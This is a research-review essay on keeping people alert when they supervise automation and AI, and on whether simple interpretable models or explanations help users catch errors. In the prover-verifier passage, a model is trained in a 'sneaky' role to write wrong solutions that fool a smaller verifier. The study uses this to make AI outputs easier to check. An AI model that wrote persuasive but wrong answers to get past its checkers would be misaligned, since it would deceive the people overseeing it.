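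People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they aren't relying on a machine. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for target objects in images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

For a weaker system to give better results, its user must be alert enough to make up for its extra failures. If the system fails five times as often, the share of failures that the user misses must fall to less than a fifth of what it was. Suppose a system gets 2 outputs in 100 wrong and its user misses half of them, so one bad output gets through. A system that gets 10 in 100 wrong would let fewer through only if its user missed less than one in ten. A more suspicious user will probably also reject more good outputs, so the user would have to miss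 even fewer bad ones for the overall results to be better.

### Busy people and steady machines

The standard experiments on this problem come from flight simulation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers simultaneously do a tracking task, manage fuel and watch engine gauges. An automatic routine dealt with most engine faults, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed. The routine caught 14 of every 16 faults for some volunteers and 9 of every 16 for others. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

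People with the switching routine detected about 82% of the faults it missed, compared with about 33% for people with a steady one. Both routines averaged roughly 72% reliability, so the difference came from the switching. A designer can't get this benefit by choosing a system that is consistently less reliable. A system whose reliability varies might keep people watching, but they would find it harder to know when to rely on it.

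The volunteers' other tasks mattered too. Parasuraman and colleagues found that volunteers who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Those with other tasks had too much to do, unlike Bainbridge's control-room operator, who had too little happening to stay attentive. For people with too many tasks, taking one away may help more than making the automation worse.

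### Complacency or a sensible use of time?

Researchers often call poor detection of this kind "complacency", but Neville Moray objected in 2003 that missed failures do not prove it. If a gauge shows a fault for 10 seconds and an operator looks at it every 40 seconds, the operator will see about a quarter of the faults. Looking more often would catch more of them but take time from other work. To show that the operator is complacent, a researcher has to work out the best rate of checking and show that the operator checks less often. Moray also allowed for the opposite error, in which a sceptical operator checks too often.

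A sensible user's detection rate can fall from 100% to zero as a system becomes more reliable. Suppose a check costs £1 of the user's time and always catches a failure that would otherwise cost £500. Checking is worthwhile if more than one output in 500 is wrong. A user whose system fails once in 100 outputs should therefore check everything and will catch every failure, while a user whose system fails once in 2,000 should check nothing and will catch none. Over 2,000 outputs, the second user is still £1,500 better off, losing £500 to one failure while the first spends £2,000 on checks.

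The weak point in this defence is that the person who saves the effort may not be the person who suffers the loss. A ship's officer saves a little effort each time he doesn't verify the ship's position, but the passengers share the risk. The amount of checking that is reasonable for him may therefore be too little for everyone else. An employer can respond by changing what the officer gains or loses from checking, without changing the navigation system.

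### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is the most direct test of whether a worse AI can lead to better results. It begins with a mathematical model in which an AI gives a recruiter a signal about a job candidate, and the recruiter uses it to work out the probability that the candidate is good. The recruiter can then accept the more likely answer or make an effort to find the right one. The effort is worth making only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C, where C is the effort measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. A more accurate AI moves more of the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates.

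The table shows the results when half the candidates are good and C is 0.2. The last column drops the assumption that checking always gives the right answer, and halves the cost of effort so that the recruiter still checks the same candidates.

| Accuracy of AI alone | Candidates checked | Wrong decisions per 100, if checking is always right | Wrong decisions per 100, if checking is right 90% of the time |
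|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no use) | 100% | 0 | 10.0 |
| 65% | 90% | 1.4 | 10.4 |
| 75% | 60% | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 87.5% | 26% | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 97% | 6% | 1.2 | 1.8 |

With perfect checking, a useless AI leads to perfect decisions because the recruiter examines everyone. Dell'Acqua chose this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, and expected a more realistic model to show a dip followed by a larger rise. The dip has almost gone in the last column. Even with perfect checking, each improvement in the AI leaves the recruiter better off once effort is subtracted, and the net value of a decision rises from 0.80 with the useless AI to 0.98 with the best one. Only someone who wants accuracy and doesn't bear the effort has reason to prefer a weaker AI, though many employers of salaried staff are roughly in that position.

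For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided, based only on the candidate's mathematical ability, whether to offer an interview. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. In the instructions, he told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications. The results cover only the last 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

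| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score using stated confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

These averages adjust for differences between recruiters. The weaker AI's one-point advantage in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), and its advantage on the score that used recruiters' confidence is borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Recruiters with the weaker AI clearly spent more time, but mostly on much the same information, as they did not open significantly more sections of each application.

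"Falling asleep" is also an odd description of these results, because recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the weaker AI took ten seconds longer per application than those working alone. That extra time shrank from 12.5 seconds over the first 16 counted applications to 7.8 over the last 16. The task took no more than about an hour, so the experiment can't show whether any of the extra attention would last a month on the job.

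Since each decision had only two possible answers, the first two rows of the table also imply what kinds of mistakes people made. In 100 applications, recruiters with the 85% AI accepted about 7 of its errors and overruled about 18 of its correct recommendations. Recruiters with the 75% AI accepted only about 1 error but overruled about 23 correct recommendations. Greater vigilance apparently led recruiters to catch more errors, as the argument for a weaker system predicts, but needless overrides offset nearly all the gain. These figures are rough, and the 1 accepted error looks too good, because it implies that recruiters caught about 95% of the weaker AI's errors, although recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time.

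Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters using the 85% AI would have been right in 85% of cases if they had followed every recommendation. Their interventions lowered this to about 74%. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as percentage. The better AI had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had been performing "well" and made "some". He suspects that the wording mattered more than the numbers. He expects the difference in accuracy to disappear in a replication, but is more hopeful that the difference in time would hold up.

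The weaker AI seemed to help mostly experienced recruiters. It raised their share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points compared with having no AI, but by only 0.4 points for less experienced recruiters. The groups are small and the estimates uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because staying alert only helps recruiters who can recognise a mistake.

The HBS AI Institute has since connected the study with AI agents that write code and carry out long tasks on their own. People supervising such agents have more to check than a yes-or-no recommendation, and nobody has shown that a weaker agent would make them check it better. In the closest comparison involving language models, which uses the ChatBench data that Kong and colleagues analysed, results were better with the stronger system. A replication of the recruiter experiment with a current AI tool would need to vary the tool's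 accuracy and its description separately, and run for weeks.

### How much of the job the machine does

Designers can also give people more to do by automating less of the job. Researchers call the machine's share of the work the degree of automation. It is low for a navigation system that only displays traffic, higher for one that recommends a route, and higher still for a car that drives the route itself. All three could be equally reliable.

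In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that with more automation, people did better in routine conditions and had less work. But they also knew less about what was going on and coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The harm was most likely when the automation chose or carried out actions as well as analysing information.

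Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. They concluded that results from simplified laboratory tasks may not apply to complex work. Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect, which concerns what people do after the automation fails.

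Both sides may be right about their own evidence. Laboratory participants often learn a task in an hour and do it alone, while control-room operators have years of training, written procedures and colleagues. Those supports could prevent the trade-off, or the simulator study may not have strained the operators enough to reveal it. The dispute affects how much of a job a designer should automate, but it gives no reason to make the automated part less accurate. If people do lose track of what is happening when a machine chooses the actions, the designer can leave the choice to them and still give them the most accurate analysis available.

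### When an aid becomes worse than none

An aid can also be so unreliable that it does more harm than good. In 2007, Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids, such as automatic alarms. On average, people did better with an aid than without one if it was right more than about 70% of the time, and worse if it was right less often. People could have ignored the poor aids, but they kept depending on them, especially when they were busy with something else.

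The 70% figure is a rough average over different tasks, and a lower figure might be acceptable in some of them. An alarm that catches 60% of otherwise invisible gas leaks may be worth having, but a yes-or-no aid that is right 60% of the time is only slightly better than a coin toss. Even so, the average leaves little room to make a system less reliable on purpose, since the weaker AI in the recruiter experiment, at about 75%, was already close to it.

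Trust fell sharply once reliability dropped below 90%, 70% or 60% in the studies that Lee and See reviewed, depending on the system and the setting. If a designer cut a system's reliability from 95% to 85% to keep its users alert, one group might check it more carefully while another stopped using it.

People also often rely too little on systems that are already reliable. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that the main danger with highly accurate AI is now that people overrule it when it is right. They underestimate its accuracy, and those responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it. The article cites a study in which an AI diagnosed a type of lung cancer from scans with about 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for experienced radiologists. Making such a system fail more often would give its users more reason to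 overrule it.

### Keeping people alert without making the system worse

A deliberately less reliable system could be justified only if it had to work with a person, its users could recognise most of its errors without rejecting many good outputs, and no method with fewer drawbacks kept them alert. None of the experiments described here meets all three conditions, and one from the 1990s suggests that temporarily handing the task back to the person is a better method.

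Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, again had people watch automated engine gauges while tracking a target and managing fuel, this time for three 30-minute sessions. During the first 40 minutes, every group detected few of the automation's failures. One group then controlled the gauges by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so, and the gauges stayed automated for everyone else. When the automation resumed, both groups detected significantly more failures than before.

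People monitored the automation better after the ten minutes of manual control, even though it was as reliable as before. Manual control may have woken them up or reminded them what a fault looks like. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it doesn't show how long the improvement would have lasted or how often people would need another turn. If people do the job less well than the automation, performance drops during manual control, but only for ten minutes, whereas a less reliable system is less reliable all day. A designer can also choose when people take over, for example during a quiet stretch of a flight.

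The US Navy studied a more ambitious version in the early 1990s. *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) describes automation that can switch itself on or off, with or without the pilot's explicit consent, in response to mission events or measurements of the pilot's workload or performance. It can hand over a whole task or only part of one. Early experiments in the programme found that changing the demands of one task also changed how people divided their effort among the others, so returning a task to a busy pilot may worsen performance on other tasks. Automation that switches itself can also cause the kind of hidden mode change that put the *Royal Majesty* aground. Scheduling handovers and announcing them clearly would avoid most of that danger.

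Another method is to show people fewer of the cases that the system gets right. In-Mind describes an AI that decides confident cases alone and passes uncertain ones to a person. Suppose it gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 40 of those errors are among the 200 cases it is least sure about. If a person reviews only those 200, errors make up one in five of the cases they see instead of one in twenty, with no change in the AI's accuracy. No one reviews the other 10 errors. The method also needs an AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on airline tasks did not meet this requirement.

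When a person must check every case, an employer can add harmless test failures. For example, airport screening software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener which ones were fake. Screeners see threats more often as a result, and the employer gets a running measure of how many each screener catches. The inserted pictures have to resemble the real threats, because a screener who has become good at spotting the same few pistols may still miss a weapon that looks different.

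## How much performance does simplicity cost?

The driving example assumed that the simple device was seven percentage points less accurate than the complex one. Researchers have measured the real gap for many tasks, and it is often close to zero when the data are a table of meaningful facts. For other tasks, such as drafting a contract, no simple system exists to compare with the complex one.

### The case that simple models lose little

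In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that short rule lists and similar models often predict about as well as neural networks on structured data with meaningful features, provided someone has prepared the data carefully. In such data, each column of a table records something a person would recognise, such as age or number of late payments. Many developers believe that they need a complex model to get the best predictions, which Rudin calls a myth, at least for this kind of data.

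Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. A program called CORELS produced a rule list that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

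The list and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error on data from Broward County, Florida. The list also gives people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If people get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

The comparison with COMPAS, however, is weak evidence about how simple models compare with the best machine learning. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks its formula would be fairly easy to follow if the company published it. But she also cites studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. The organisers told entrants to build a black box, a model too complicated to follow, and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead, and Rudin reports no difference in performance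 between the two approaches.

In one of her own projects, being able to read the model improved accuracy. Her team was predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms. It improved more when the team could see what a model was doing and so found and corrected errors in the data. They inspected the model before anyone used it, as did the researchers who found the fault in the apartment formula.

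Rudin writes that she has never found a high-stakes task that needed a black box. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with tables of data. She also suspects that published comparisons exaggerate the performance advantage of black boxes, because journals often reject papers that find small differences, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. People who publish interpretable methods have the same incentive to favor their own.

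Simple models can also cost more to build. CORELS looks for the list with the smallest value of

share of cases wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy the designer would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when doing so removes at least one percentage point of error. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem in general, although CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data.

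### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin begins her explanation by observing that many different models often predict almost equally well. The Rashomon set consists of all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

Suppose a bank knows three yes-or-no facts about each loan applicant: a missed payment, a recent change of address and an earlier bankruptcy. These make eight types of applicant, and the bank has records of 100 past loans for each. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible models that predict either repayment or default for each type. The most accurate one predicts what most applicants of each type did.

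Now suppose that five types split clearly, 80 to 20, while the other three split 51 to 49. The best model is right in 553 of the 800 cases, or 69.1%. Reversing its prediction for a type that split 51 to 49 adds two mistakes, so eight models, including the best, are within six mistakes of it. If the rule "predict default after a missed payment" agrees with the best model on the five clear types, it is one of those eight and is right in at least 68.4% of cases.

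The result changes if all eight types split 80 to 20. The best model is then right in 80% of cases, and no other model is within six mistakes of it. If the one-fact rule still disagrees with the best model on three types, it is right in only 57.5% of cases. The simple rule lost little accuracy in the first version because the outcomes were hard to predict. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues more generally that noise in the world produces large numbers of equally good models.

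The example assumed that the simple rule agreed with the best model wherever the answer was clear, which is not guaranteed. The formal argument, which began with *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), needs a similar assumption. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) states it using a distance between models, which is small when they make similar predictions. If every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, the Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls of radius δ that fit inside it. The argument does not apply where complex models have no simple model that close.

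A designer can't easily measure the size of a Rashomon set, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the data, the set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

Agarwal proves in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* that, within his formal framework, for any simple model there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. This is compatible with the findings above, because the proof doesn't establish how large the improvement is. In the bank's first set of records, the best model does beat the one-fact rule, but by at most six cases in 800.

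### How to build a scoring rule

Jongbin Jung and colleagues set out an easy way of making simple models in *Simple rules for complex decisions*. They call it select, regress and round:

1. **Select.** Choose a small number of features, adding at each step the one that most improves the predictions.
2. **Regress.** Fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability.
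3. **Round.** Rescale the weights so that the largest has a chosen size, such as 10, then round each to a whole number.

If the largest weight were 1.6 and another were 0.96, multiplying both by 6.25 would give 10 and 6.

They first applied the idea to bail, using 165,000 cases from a large American city. Judges there had to decide whether to release defendants without bail, given the risk that they would miss a court date. For this example the researchers chose two features that they already knew to be good predictors:

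| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One version of the rule releases defendants scoring below 10.5. A 35-year-old who has missed two court dates scores 10 and is released, while a 24-year-old who has missed one scores 12 and has to post bail. The researchers estimated that this rule would release 84% of defendants, compared with the 69% released by judges, and that the share missing a court date would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest with 64 features performed almost exactly as well as the two-feature score.

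These are estimates because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers tested whether the estimates would change if judges had acted on information missing from the records, and they typically changed by a percentage point or less. The estimates also assume that the court always follows the rule, so they exclude any gain or loss from judges overriding it.

Simplicity reduced accuracy more when Jung and colleagues compared models on 22 public datasets, covering subjects such as credit and heart disease. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Rules with at most five features and whole-number weights from −3 to 3 averaged 87%, while random forests with every feature averaged 92%. The researchers consider this gap smaller than one might have expected. Still, the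 simple rules put 13 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, compared with 8 for the random forests.

Rounding the weights caused little of that loss, less than one point. Logistic regression with all the features did no better than the short rules. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from patterns that no weighted sum of the features can capture.

Rudin doubts that rounding the weights of a logistic regression usually gives an accurate model, and prefers programs that search directly for the best whole-number weights. Jung and colleagues compared their quicker rounding method with one such program, SLIM, which they allowed up to six hours per model. On the datasets they tested, both methods averaged 86% correct classifications.

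They also offer a mathematical reason why crude rules work so well. If simplifying a model is like adding random noise to its scores, then

AUC of simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of full model) / √(1 + γ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the original scores among cases with the same outcome. If the AUC starts at 0.92, a γ of 0.1 lowers it to about 0.91, and a γ of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.87. Moderate noise has a limited effect because it changes the AUC only when it reverses the order of two cases, and most pairs have scores too far apart for that.

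### Accuracy and understanding in the same study

Most comparisons of this kind assume a model is understandable because of its type, without testing whether people understand it. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured both accuracy and understanding in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They built two interpretable and two black-box models for each of two tasks: identifying Portuguese students at risk of failing and estimating house prices in King County, Washington. Participants then tried to predict a model's output for a particular student or house and to say which feature had mattered most.

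The two kinds of model were about equally accurate on general measures. The black boxes did better only on precision among the top 25%, the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases that a model ranks highest. This is the measure that matters for a school that can afford extra help for only a quarter of its students, and a designer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the black boxes' advantage.

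The study found no statistically significant difference in how well participants understood the interpretable models and the black boxes, and the best average scores on both tasks came from people working with black boxes. Participants shown a diagram of a decision tree often named the feature at the top as the most important, whether or not it was. The study tested understanding, not reliance, and a larger one might have found a difference. Still, the results are a reason not to give up even a little accuracy for a model that is called interpretable without evidence that people understand it better.

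Much of the recent work concerns additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. They cannot normally represent interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. This is why the apartment formula overvalued extra bathrooms. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when complicated interactions dominate the data, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. The paper also notes that combining many decision trees works much better than using a single tree, but is harder to interpret. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) adds that the smooth curves in additive models can miss sudden jumps, such as a price that changes at a legal age limit.

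*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a number, the same few methods usually performed best, including a modern additive model called the explainable boosting machine. When the task was to choose between two classes, no method led consistently, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in predicting which would do best. The study did not include black-box models, so it doesn't measure the performance gap between them and interpretable ones. Its results do suggest that a designer who tries only one simple model may overestimate how much performance simplicity sacrifices, because another simple model might have done better. The study also found that methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train.

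*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that a neural network designed to show the separate effect of each feature predicted about as well as its black-box counterpart. The network is a transformer, the kind of model behind chatbots, applied to tables. Users can see what each column contributes, but they could never work through the calculation themselves. Such a result shows that a model can be made partly interpretable with little or no loss of accuracy, but not that a simple algorithm would predict as well.

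### Images, language and open-ended tasks

Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought large gains in image recognition. Unlike a column in a table, a single pixel has no meaning on its own. A short rule about five pixels can't identify a bird, because the bird might be anywhere in the picture. Jung and colleagues left image recognition out of their 22 datasets, so their five-point gap does not apply to it.

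Her answer for images is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But a deep network still determines what counts as a resemblance, so a user can see which parts matched but not why.

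Language raises the same difficulty, since the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Sometimes people can turn text into a table first. The New York grid data included written repair reports, and the most accurate models Rudin's team found were short ones built on meaningful features. This works when the final output is a prediction, but a points table can't produce a contract or a computer program. A small language model is no substitute for a simple algorithm either, because even Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of the models compared earlier, has about 600 million parameters.

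### The price of answers people can check

A system that cannot be simple might still give answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy models from the GPT-4 family lose on grade-school maths problems when their answers are made easy to check.

The researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was right. The decline was worst on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

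The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the verifier accepts.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's next round of training, so the same tricks stop working.

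OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that after several rounds of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and the answers were more accurate. The method kept half of the accuracy gained by training only for correctness, a loss that the researchers call a "legibility tax". However, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness.

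*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the more readable model and 80% for the less readable one. That gap is hard to make up. To do as well with the more readable model as they would by accepting every answer from the other, a person would have to catch and correct half of its mistakes without rejecting any right answers.

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overstated the loss in performance, because their model had to solve and explain each problem in the same text. They proposed separating the two jobs, which Kim and Lee have since done. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution to be easier to check, keeping the same answer. Training rewarded the translator for making right answers convincing and penalized it for making wrong ones convincing.

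The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A model trained in roughly the earlier way managed only 22.3%, but that comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the older method may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They also used small models, including one from 2023. The accuracy figure shows that the translator copied the solver's answers faithfully, including the 43% that were wrong. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations, so it is still unknown whether a reader would notice those errors.

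Researchers also disagree on what to measure. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some define legibility by whether a weaker model can catch errors, and others by whether a person can follow the reasoning. It also warns that an argument may read smoothly but omit a step that only a stronger model could supply.

### No cost, small cost or no simple system

A designer can find out whether a simpler model would perform worse by testing several simple and complex models on the same records. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

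If a simple model is just as accurate, as in the bail and FICO cases, the designer can choose it without losing capability, and it is easier to inspect and often needs less information. Its users may still overrule it more than they should, as Tapestry's allocators did with their simple average, so the designer has to decide separately how much of the method to show them.

Lee and See's trade-off is real when simplicity reduces performance only slightly, and the size of the reduction matters a great deal. If the simple navigation device were right on 90% of trips instead of 85%, the driver would have to catch only 25% of its bad routes to match the complex device, instead of 58%. The designer also has to check which cases account for the loss, since a small drop in overall accuracy can hide a larger one, for example among the students who most need help.

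The reason a simpler model loses little accuracy can also make its mistakes hard to catch. The bank's best model was wrong in 31% of cases because applicants who looked the same on paper behaved differently. A loan officer who had only the same three facts could not have told which predictions would be wrong.

For tasks that no simple system can do, the designer can use the most capable system, limit what it is allowed to do, or leave the work to people. A weaker language model is less accurate, and its algorithm is still not simple. Training a strong model to write answers that people can check is more promising, but it makes the whole system more complicated, and so far the only evidence that it helps people comes from grade-school maths.

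## Can explanations, displays, training or a proven record replace simplicity?

When no simple system can do a job, or the simple one loses too much accuracy, a designer can keep the complex system and help people judge it. Lee and See left open how far interface design and training could do this. Such a measure works only if users reject more of the system's bad outputs without rejecting many more of its good ones, rather than just following the system more often.

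### Explaining each output

A designer can add explanations to a complex model without changing the model. LIME, a popular program for this, makes small changes to a case, such as deleting words from a review, and uses the model's responses to work out which words mattered most. It then highlights those words for the user. If the model calls a beer review positive mainly because of the word "bottle", the user has a reason to doubt it.

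In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Earlier studies had mostly used AIs that were far more accurate than the participants. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Those participants would have done better by accepting every AI answer without reading the explanation.

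Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good: deciding whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, kept about 100 for each version of each task. All workers who had an AI saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation of the recommended answer or of the two most likely answers.

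People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations didn't improve their results further. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the recommendation. Even explanations prepared by a person made no significant difference.

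On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong. Because the AI is usually right, a small benefit on its good recommendations can cancel a large harm on its bad ones. Suppose people working with an 84% accurate AI on a two-answer task reject 60% of its wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones. They are then right in 89.4% of cases. If explanations cut these rates to 45% and 2%, they are right in 89.5%. Overall accuracy hardly changes, but people accept over a third more of the AI's errors, which matters if those errors do serious harm.

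One exception was book reviews, where explanations of the recommended answer made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see its mistakes themselves. Users also liked some explanations more than their results justified. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-prepared explanations rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

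Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found much the same with 300 online workers who predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. The explanations were short rules stating which facts were enough to produce the AI's prediction. The AI's predictions helped workers predict incomes, but adding explanations made no significant difference. Neither helped significantly with reoffending, where the AI could improve little on people's own predictions because it was right only about 69% of the time, compared with 64% for people without it.

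These AIs could only choose between fixed answers, whereas a chatbot can argue for its advice in fluent prose. In 2025, Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested three ways of improving people's reliance on advice from language models. Their 400 participants answered law school questions and estimated quantities in images. All three methods reduced overreliance but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate.

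### Feeling that one understands

Explanations can also raise trust without helping people sort good outputs from bad. In Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), *The role of trust in automation reliance*, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with an automated aid. After seeing the aid make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Learning why it might err increased their trust and reliance, including when that trust was unwarranted.

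Explaining why a system made a mistake may make the mistake look like an exception. For example, a driver who hears that a navigation system is less reliable in new housing estates may forgive an error there and trust the system everywhere else, including abroad, where its map is old. The explanation is useful only if the driver can recognise a new estate and checks the route more carefully there.

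In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found that merely believing an explanation was available could give people an illusion of understanding an algorithm, which could lead to unfounded reliance on it. They attribute the illusion to a feeling of empowerment. A button labelled "Why this answer?" might therefore increase reliance even among users who never press it.

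### Showing confidence and system state

A confidence score directly estimates how likely an output is to be right, and in the review experiments it was hard for explanations to improve on that score. For each kind of review, 7 of the AI's 8 errors were among the 25 of its 50 recommendations with the lower confidence, so a user who rechecked only that half would have come across nearly all the mistakes.

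Bansal and colleagues tried to build on this by explaining both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low, and only the recommended one when it was high. Users agreed less often with the low-confidence recommendations, as intended, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. A user who suspects a mistake still has to find the right answer.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had the same difficulty in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to predict from eight facts in census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers made a prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. Some saw how often the AI was right about similar people, such as nine times out of ten. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. The AI was right on 75% of these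 cases, and the workers alone on 65%.

Workers who couldn't see the AI's confidence used its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who could see it used the answer more when confidence was above 80%, even if they had to hand over the case without knowing what the AI would say. Their trust had gained resolution, in the sense used earlier, but their decisions were no more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were hard for people too, and the AI was still more accurate than people, on average, on its least certain cases. If, for example, the AI is right on 55% of those cases and the user on 52%, the user gains nothing by taking them over, however accurate the confidence score is.

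Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage by training a version of the AI without marital status, the most useful of the eight facts, and telling the workers that the AI lacked it. This did not significantly change how much the workers trusted the AI, and the advantage was not enough for them to improve on it. Confidence scores should help more when the person has another source of information, as when a doctor can order a second test. A follow-up experiment with explanations instead of scores showed no benefit, but it had only nine participants.

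Confidence scores also have to be accurate. The language model that classified the reviews produced inaccurate scores, which Bansal and colleagues had to correct using separate data. If the scores don't distinguish a system's successes from its failures, as with most of the airline agents discussed earlier, displaying them only gives users another reason to trust incorrect outputs.

People supervising a machine that acts continuously also need to know what it is doing and what it will do next. In 2022, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 controlled experiments on showing operators this information. Operators' awareness of the situation and performance tended to improve without extra workload, although results varied with the task and how well the display fitted into the operator's main screen.

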